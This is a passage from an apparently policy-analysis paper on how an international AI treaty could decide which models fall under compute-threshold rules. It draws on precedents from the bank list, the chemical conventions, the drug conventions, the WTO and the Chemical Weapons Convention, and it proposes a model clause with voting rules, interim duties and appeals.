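| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities |

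For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The score is the weighted sum of these shares, multiplied by 10,000:

S = 10,000 × Σ w(k) × x(k) / X(k)

Here x(k) is the bank's amount for indicator k, X(k) is the sample total, and the weights w(k) add up to 1. A bank with a score of 130 or more goes on the list. For example, a bank that scores 150, 120, 90, 200 and 140 in the five categories averages 140 and is included. If it sold enough derivatives to cut its complexity score from 200 to 140, its average would fall to 128, below the cut-off.

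Because the score measures shares, no score would change if every bank doubled in size. The sample's scores add up to no more than 10,000, so at most 76 banks could reach 130. An AI rule built this way, for example on each developer's share of the industry's computing power, would never cover hundreds of firms. But it would also fail to respond if all the leading models became more dangerous together.

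#### Limits on judgement

Supervisors can depart from the score, including by adding a bank below the cut-off, but under the Basel Committee's rules they should do so only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. They must judge how much damage the bank's failure would do worldwide, not how likely it is to fail. This avoids the question of a firm's vulnerability, which helped defeat the American designation of MetLife.

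In 2022 the Basel Committee also agreed to use judgement in banks' favour. It gives less weight to the business that euro-area banks do across borders within the area, in recognition of the closer integration of banking supervision there. This adjustment can move a bank to a lower group on the list but cannot remove it from the list.

The Basel Committee (2025) published the sample totals and the indicators for individual banks with the 2025 list, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. A government that wanted to spare its own bank would therefore have to explain a visible departure from the formula.

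#### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, as the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports. The score also determines each bank's group, or "bucket", and its extra capital as a percentage of its assets weighted by risk:

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
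| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ and Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas rose from 2 to 3, and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ fell from 2 to 1. The FSB attributed the changes mainly to shifts in the size and structure of banks' business, with the complexity indicators having the largest effect. A bank with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €4 billion of capital after a move like BNP Paribas's. That requirement is substantial but much less severe than a ban, and the bank can reduce it by changing its business.

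The list follows a fixed timetable. The 2025 list used data from the end of 2024, appeared in November 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025). The data behind a bank's score are therefore nearly a year old when the list appears and two years old when the new capital requirement applies.

#### A list without a treaty

The FSB was not created by treaty and cannot order a bank to do anything. National authorities impose the capital requirements under their own laws, and they can set higher ones. The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule, for example, made American banks calculate a second score and meet whichever requirement was higher. A bank that wants to contest its requirement has to do so through its national regulator and courts.

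The FSB decides by consensus, as the Rotterdam conference does when it lists a chemical, but it has published a list every year. Its members agreed on the method in advance, so they do not have to negotiate each bank from scratch. A French official who opposed BNP Paribas's move would have had to persuade the other members to ignore a score that everyone could check. The home countries of all the listed banks also take part, and their regulators already had the power to supervise those banks and inspect their accounts. Few countries have comparable powers over AI developers.

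### What goes with speed and with deadlock

The times in the table below have different starting points, because the records do not allow a common one.

| System | Screen | Expert stage | Decision | Opt-out | Time taken | Decided or blocked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Numbers for persistence, build-up and spread, with other evidence allowed | Review committee, in three stages | Consensus, or three-quarters of votes cast | Yes | About 4 years from proposal to listing | Pentachlorophenol, listed by vote in 2015 |
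| Rotterdam Convention | Usually national bans or restrictions in two regions | Chemical Review Committee | Consensus | No | More than 20 years since parties agreed the criteria were met, still unresolved | Chrysotile, blocked again in 2025 |
| UN drug conventions | None | WHO expert committee | 1961: simple majority of votes cast; 1971: two-thirds of all members | 1961: no; 1971: partial | 22 months from recommendation to vote | Cannabis, removed from Schedule IV in 2020 by 27 to 25 |
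| Global bank list | Score of 130 or more | Supervisors in the Basel Committee | FSB consensus, based on an agreed score | No formal opt-out, but no treaty duty either | 11 months from data to list | BNP Paribas, moved up in 2026 |

The longest deadlock occurred where one government could block each listing and had no way to accept the listing while protecting its own industry. Decisions came faster where a majority could overrule objectors, or where members had agreed on the formula beforehand. A regular calendar probably also helped. The drug commission votes every year and the bank list comes out every November, while the chemical conferences meet only every two years.

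Comparing four systems is not enough to show that the voting rule caused these differences. The systems differ in subject, membership and how much the losing side gives up, and any of these could explain part of the result. Chrysotile is also an extreme case, because the consensus rule mainly blocks chemicals that a determined producer wants to keep selling. The Rotterdam list still grew from 39 chemicals in 2006 to 56 before the 2025 conference, with every addition made by consensus.

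Comparisons within a single dispute are better evidence. India's objection blocked the listing of pentachlorophenol until the conference approved it by vote. The chemical, the experts and the governments were the same before and after. The chlorpyrifos case is weaker evidence of the same effect because the Stockholm Convention combined the threat of a vote with exemptions and opt-outs.

Even the faster systems are slow compared with AI development. The nitazenes took five months to go from expert recommendation to decision, even though no important industry was opposed. Provisional controls like those in the 1961 drug convention would therefore matter more for AI than for drugs, since the wait for a decision could cover much of a model's commercial life.

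## Designing the decision procedure for an AI treaty

An AI treaty with a hybrid trigger would need both a compute threshold and a procedure for disputed cases. The procedure has to specify who can exempt or designate a model, how many votes that takes, and what happens to the model by default if the deciding body reaches no decision. A state that prefers the default outcome has a reason to delay the decision. For a capable model below the threshold, that state will usually be the one hosting the developer.

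### Triggers in existing proposals

Most proposals for an AI treaty start with a training compute threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten of proposals published since 2023. The thresholds range from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which they would ban training entirely or allow it only at an international laboratory.

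The reviewers' own proposal, a "conditional AI safety treaty", leaves the compute threshold open. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both over time. They could also add other measures to the trigger. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits, and states would have to pause a model if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable.

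This gives experts a lot of discretion but leaves the default unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops until they are. But the duty to pause arises only if they determine that the model does pose such a risk. If the institutes disagreed with each other, a developer could argue that it was free to continue.

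*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a broader plan for reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The group behind it, ControlAI, wants independent national regulators to license developers and enforce safety rules on models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". The trigger would use measured capability as well as compute, but the phrase doesn't make clear whether a model must exceed both limits or only one. Regulators applying a benchmark would have less room for judgement than the institutes, because the outcome depends on a score.

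Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely more heavily on compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They settle for compute because nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Officials could permit larger runs for safe purposes such as self-driving cars. They could not designate a single model below 10^22 FLOP and would have to lower that threshold for everyone. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, to keep models below the threshold weak. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same approval rules.

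Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also starts with compute, but describes its figures as initial proxies for capability. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would enforce a compute limit partly through hardware, so that a large data centre could not exceed it without authorisation.

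Finland and Norway took the opposite approach on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It gives no compute figure and does not specify who would set the thresholds or decide whether a model had crossed one. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed at the launch, but the United States and China did not. Canada has separately proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to support in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

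### If nobody decides

Suppose a treaty copies the structure of the EU's AI Act and gives the decisions to a council of states. Three features then determine what a deadlock does:

1. A model above the compute figure is under the strict rules without any vote.
2. Exempting that model takes a vote, and so does designating a model below the figure.
3. If a vote fails, the model's status does not change.

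When a vote deadlocks, a model above the compute threshold stays regulated by presumption, and a model below it stays unregulated unless it has already been designated. Requiring more votes for a decision makes deadlock more frequent, and so makes both outcomes more likely.

The first feature holds only if states agree on the count. If the host state reports 9 × 10^25 operations and a rival estimates 1.1 × 10^26, somebody has to decide which figure is right before a 10^26 presumption can apply. A precise counting rule reduces such disputes. For example, to handle differences in numerical precision, Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

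Drafters can set the second feature differently for each kind of decision. A treaty could let an exemption take effect after 60 days unless enough states objected, and do the same for a designation that experts had recommended.

The third is true in law but may not be in practice. A treaty binds states, and a developer normally has to obey it only if its own state has passed a law requiring it to. If that state refuses to enforce the rules, a presumed model is still legally covered, but its developer can ignore them. A right to opt out, like the one in the Stockholm Convention, would have the same effect.

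The argument also assumes that host states protect their developers. They often will, as countries that produce chrysotile asbestos have protected their producers. But a government may want strict rules for its own company if they also bind foreign competitors, and it may fear the model itself. Above the compute threshold, the host usually wants the exemption, but a rival state could refuse to exempt a weak model in order to burden a competitor or win a concession on something else.

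How much a deadlock matters depends on the duties. If developers only have to report incidents, one whose exemption is deadlocked loses some time and money, but if a covered model needs permission before training, the same deadlock amounts to a ban.

MIRI's draft shows how one treaty can contain defaults that favor different outcomes. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body headed by a Director-General. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

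| Question | Who decides | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | No decision needed | The ban applies |
| Exception for a safe use, such as medical technology | Technical body, subject to veto | The ban applies |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run that shows worrying capabilities | Technical body, subject to veto | The run continues |
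| Urgent change to a compute figure | Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Executive Council, by consensus | No inspection takes place |

If council members disagree, declared training runs cannot start, which fits the draft's cautious aim. But inspections cannot go ahead either, so a member secretly training a model could block an inspection of its own site.

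### Three voting rules in a council of 20

In a council of 20, it takes 21 − q states to block a decision that needs q votes. Under consensus, a single state can block. A two-thirds rule requires 14 votes, so it takes seven states to block.

A third option is to let an expert panel decide and allow the council to overturn its decision by a three-quarters majority, or 15 votes. Six states can then protect the panel's decision by not voting to overturn it.

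| Rule | Exempting a weak model above the figure | Designating a capable model below the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | One state can prevent it | One state, including the host, can prevent it |
| Two-thirds of the council | Seven states can prevent it | The host and six allies can prevent it |
| Expert decision, unless three-quarters overturn it | Takes effect if the panel agrees, unless 15 states object | Takes effect if the panel agrees, unless 15 states object |

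Suppose each of the 20 states independently has a 70 per cent chance of supporting the designation of a dangerous model. The chance of consensus is 0.7^20, or less than one in 1,000, while the chance of at least 14 votes in favour is about 61 per cent. If the panel has already designated the model, the chance that at least 15 states will vote to overturn the decision is less than one in 20,000.

The expert rule is much less attractive when the panel is wrong. If each state has a 70 per cent chance of opposing a mistaken designation, the council will overturn it only about 42 per cent of the time. That figure assumes states vote independently, which they do not. Six states with competing developers could vote together to protect a mistaken decision, and a host and six allies could block a sound one under the two-thirds rule.

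Under the expert rule, states that could no longer block decisions in the council would therefore try to appoint loyal experts to the panel. A treaty could limit the number of experts from any one state, give each expert a single long term and bar them from working for developers. It would also need to prevent deadlock within the panel, for example by giving it an odd number of members and banning abstentions.

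### Precedents for decisions that stand unless overturned

States have accepted this kind of rule before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory to settle doubts about compliance. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 votes, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state facing inspection takes part in the decision.

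MIRI's draft models its challenge inspections on this procedure but reverses the default by requiring consensus for an inspection. Under the draft, a state would have only 24 hours to open a site, but the deadline would start only after the council had agreed. The reversed default matters especially in a council of two, where each member is the state the other most wants to inspect.

The chemical weapons rule went untested for the convention's first 25 years because no state requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence, and it risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could reduce this reluctance by letting the expert panel start an inspection itself.

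The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a stronger version of the rule for legal disputes. Before 1995, trade panels' reports needed consensus, so the losing state could block a ruling against itself. WTO members now adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one of the parties appeals or all the members present agree to reject it. The winning state can secure adoption by refusing to agree to a rejection. Under this rule, a single state in the 20-member council could protect an expert decision from rejection.

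That change still left ways to block a ruling. WTO members appoint judges to the Appellate Body by consensus, and the United States refused to approve new ones. The body needs three judges to hear a case, and the terms of two of its last three ended in December 2019. A losing state can now prevent a ruling's adoption by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a dispute with the EU over nickel exports. An AI treaty would need a default for appointments and appeals as well as for the original decision.

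### A model clause

The following illustrative clause uses the expert rule and a figure of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes a panel of 15 experts and a council of 20 states. The "host state" is the one where the developer trains the model or has its headquarters.

1. A general-purpose AI model is covered if its developer uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train it. The host state must notify the panel at least 30 days before training starts.
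2. The panel may exempt a covered model if tests show that it is far less capable than the leading models and cannot perform any dangerous task listed in the annex. The exemption applies only to the version that the panel examined.
3. The panel must designate a model below the figure if the evidence shows that it matched the leading models on the day the case opened, or that it can perform a listed task.
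4. The panel decides by majority within 45 days of opening a case. If it misses the deadline, a model above the figure stays covered, and a model below it stays outside the rules except for any interim duties.
5. If five experts find credible evidence for designation, the developer must secure the model's weights, report incidents and postpone any publication of the weights. These interim duties last until the panel decides, but no longer than 90 days unless the host state withholds evidence.
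6. The panel's decision takes effect at once. It stands unless 15 council members vote to overturn it within 30 days.
7. A state must give inspectors access within 72 hours of the panel's request. If it refuses, the panel may assume that the missing evidence supports coverage.
8. Any member state may appeal to a standing tribunal within 30 days of the panel's decision. The decision applies during the appeal and becomes final if the tribunal does not rule within 90 days.
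9. The panel may propose a new compute figure. It takes effect for every member state after 60 days unless seven council members object.

The 30-day notice in the first paragraph only gives the panel early information. A treaty that required permission to train would need separate approval rules and a different default, since a missed deadline would then stop the run.

### Four models under the clause

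These four models are hypothetical. The first took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train but is far less capable than the leading models. The second, which a company distilled from a larger model, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and matches the best models. A state laboratory secretly trained the third with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourth took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is close to the frontier and belongs to a start-up with $8 million in revenue.

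| Model | Before any decision | Under consensus | Under a two-thirds rule | Under the model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Covered | One state can keep it covered | Seven states can keep it covered | Exempt if the panel agrees, unless 15 states object |
| Distilled | Free | Its host can keep it free | Its host and six allies can keep it free | Interim duties, then designation unless 15 states object |
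| State laboratory's | Covered on paper | Nothing happens until someone finds it | Nothing happens until someone finds it | The panel can demand access, and refusal counts against the state |
| Start-up's | Covered | Stays covered unless every state agrees to exempt it | Stays covered unless 14 states vote to exempt it | Stays covered because it is capable |

The developer of the weak model cannot get its exemption before training, because the clause requires test results instead of a forecast. It must therefore protect the model and report incidents during the run. These duties are unnecessary if the model turns out as weak as expected, but waiting for test results avoids exempting a model that turns out unexpectedly strong.

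The voting rule matters most for the distilled model. If designation required consensus, the country hosting the model could block it indefinitely, whatever the tests showed. A treaty also makes such a model easier to find than a national law does. Few people inside one country have a strong reason to report a capable model below the compute threshold, but foreign governments would want to know whether a rival's company had avoided the rules. Some would make weak accusations to harass a competitor, so five experts must find credible evidence before any duty begins.

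No voting rule can do much about a secret model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors or the equivalent. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a site could perform 10^26 operations in about 293 days. A state could therefore hide a slightly smaller site and still reach 10^26 operations within a year. Whistleblowers and chip purchases might reveal the site, but the state could refuse to admit inspectors.

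The panel could then treat the suspected model as covered, although this would achieve little without consequences for the state. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement under which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The threat of losing access to imports would work better against a state that depends on foreign chips than against the United States, which designs most of the world's advanced chips, or China, which is building its own supply.

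The start-up's model stays covered because the clause has no revenue test. In California, the same developer would not have to publish a safety plan.

### Evidence and secrets

A panel needs evidence of how much compute a developer used and what the model can do. Compute is easier to check when the owner of the machines cooperates. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and hardware records as usable today, and reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measures such as power and network use. But nobody has systematically tested that software against an operator who disguises the work. One cloud company's records also do not cover computers the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

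Meters built into the chips could count operations more reliably. They would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty that began sooner would have to rely mainly on inspectors and records. Ansari argues that the hardware need only reveal tampering, since no device can fully resist tampering by a determined state.

Scholefield and colleagues note that national AI safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive capability tests only on models developed in their own country. Other states would then have to accept results from an institute that answers to a government with an interest in the outcome. The panel could choose the tests, let the institute run them at the developer's site and send foreign observers to watch.

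A council of governments also needs evidence that non-specialists can understand. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests whose results clearly justify action, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be more persuasive than a score on biology questions, but it would take too long for a 45-day decision. The panel would have to commission these trials in advance for the most important dangers and use them to learn which quick tests predict their results.

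Developers and governments will resist handing over code, data or military information. Under MIRI's draft, a developer must show inspectors all its training code and data before a monitored run. The inspectors can examine the material on site but cannot take data away. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers during an inspection, if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

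MIRI's draft protects secrets less well from the United States and China, because the technical body must give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered. A French or Japanese developer would send details of its methods to two governments whose companies compete with it. This access may help those governments trust the treaty, but it gives other states a reason to stay out. A panel could instead receive compute totals and test results from inspectors approved by both the host and the panel, and ask for code only if those left serious doubt.

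The panel's reasons can be sensitive too. A decision explaining exactly how a model helped testers attack a power grid would help an attacker. The panel could publish the model's name, the type of danger and the vote, and give the full reasons only to the host state, the developer and the tribunal.

### Interim duties and appeals

Interim duties protect the public while the panel works, at some cost to developers whose models turn out to be harmless. If p is the probability that a model deserves designation, H is the harm that the duties would prevent and C is their cost to a harmless developer, imposing them is worthwhile when

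p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (C + H). If a delay costs the developer $20 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm, the duties are worthwhile above a probability of about 2 per cent. Nobody can measure H this precisely, but the calculation explains why interim duties can rest on weaker evidence than a final designation.

It also shows which duties to impose first. Delaying the publication of weights is especially valuable because a developer can still publish them a few weeks late but cannot recall them afterwards. Ordering a company to withdraw a product that millions of people already use would be far more disruptive and might need stronger evidence.

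The duties need an end date, or five experts could in effect designate a model by themselves. MIRI's draft gives its Director-General a similar but broader power to change compute figures immediately, for 30 days, when delay would endanger security. The US or Chinese government could then end the change by refusing to extend it. The model clause's 90 days give the panel time to finish even if it opens a second round of tests, and a host state cannot make the duties expire by withholding evidence.

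An appeal can correct a mistaken decision that the council is unwilling to overturn. States that oppose an exemption should be able to appeal, as should the host of a designated model, since either decision can be wrong. The tribunal could check whether the panel followed the procedure and whether its evidence supported its conclusion, without repeating every test. It should also accept new test results, because researchers may discredit a test after the panel has reasonably relied on it.

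Judges should remain in office until their successors take over, to avoid the WTO's problem. The clause also makes the panel's decision final if the tribunal misses its deadline. This favours whichever side won at the panel stage, so a host state gains nothing by disabling the tribunal after a designation. It could still gain by doing so after an exemption, which is a reason to limit each exemption to a single version.

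### Changing the figure by tacit acceptance

Under "tacit acceptance", an amendment takes effect after a set time unless enough states object. The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea adopted this procedure for most technical rules because amendments to the 1960 version had needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the member states, and none ever got enough. After the members' maritime safety committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority, the other states normally have two years to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after that.

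Objections defeat an amendment if they come from more than a third of the member states, or from states with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. A similar test based on AI computing power would probably let the United States veto amendments alone. The model clause counts only states and requires seven objections to defeat an amendment, a little over a third of the council.

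The shipping timetable of two and a half years is too slow for updating a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would fall by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, in that time. A threshold of 10^26 would be badly out of date before its replacement took effect. Over the clause's 60 days, the compute needed would fall by only about 17 per cent.

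Under shipping treaties, states that object to an amendment do not have to follow it, even if it passes. That is tolerable because other countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports. An AI treaty could not allow it, because the state with the leading developer could object and keep the old compute threshold. But a rule that binds objectors makes ratification harder. The US Senate, for example, might hesitate to approve a treaty whose scope could grow without another Senate vote.

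Drafters could allow tacit acceptance only for lowering the figure and require 14 positive votes to raise it. That would suit a treaty meant to prevent a particular danger, because deadlock would never release models from the rules. But deadlock would also leave more weak models covered as ordinary training runs grew, and the panel would face more exemption requests each year. A treaty aimed only at the leading models should use the same procedure to raise or lower the figure.

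### The cost of delay

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that the leading model has a horizon of 27 hours when a case opens, and that the leading horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Growth over t months is then

2^(t / 3.6)

| Time until a decision | Growth in the leading time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
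|---|---|---|
| 45 days, the panel's deadline | 1.3 times | 36 hours |
| 75 days, including the council's time to overturn | 1.6 times | 43 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

These numbers extrapolate an assumed trend, and real progress could be slower or faster. They also describe the leading models, while the model awaiting a decision improves only if its developer updates it. A longer time horizon does not translate directly into greater danger, because a model that can do ten times as much programming work is not necessarily ten times as good at helping someone make a weapon.

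Even so, the calculation shows how a host state could win by delaying the decision. Suppose the distilled model has a 27-hour horizon, equal to that of the best models when the case opens. After a year of argument, the leading models reach 272 hours, about ten times as long. If the test compares models on the day of the decision, the distilled model no longer qualifies as one of the most advanced, although it is as capable as before. The model clause therefore compares models on the day the case opened.

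Even with a fixed comparison date, a decision that takes a year will concern a model two generations old if the developer replaces its distilled model every six months. The panel would need to apply its decision to direct successors unless the developer showed that they were weaker. Otherwise, the host state could restart the same argument with each release.
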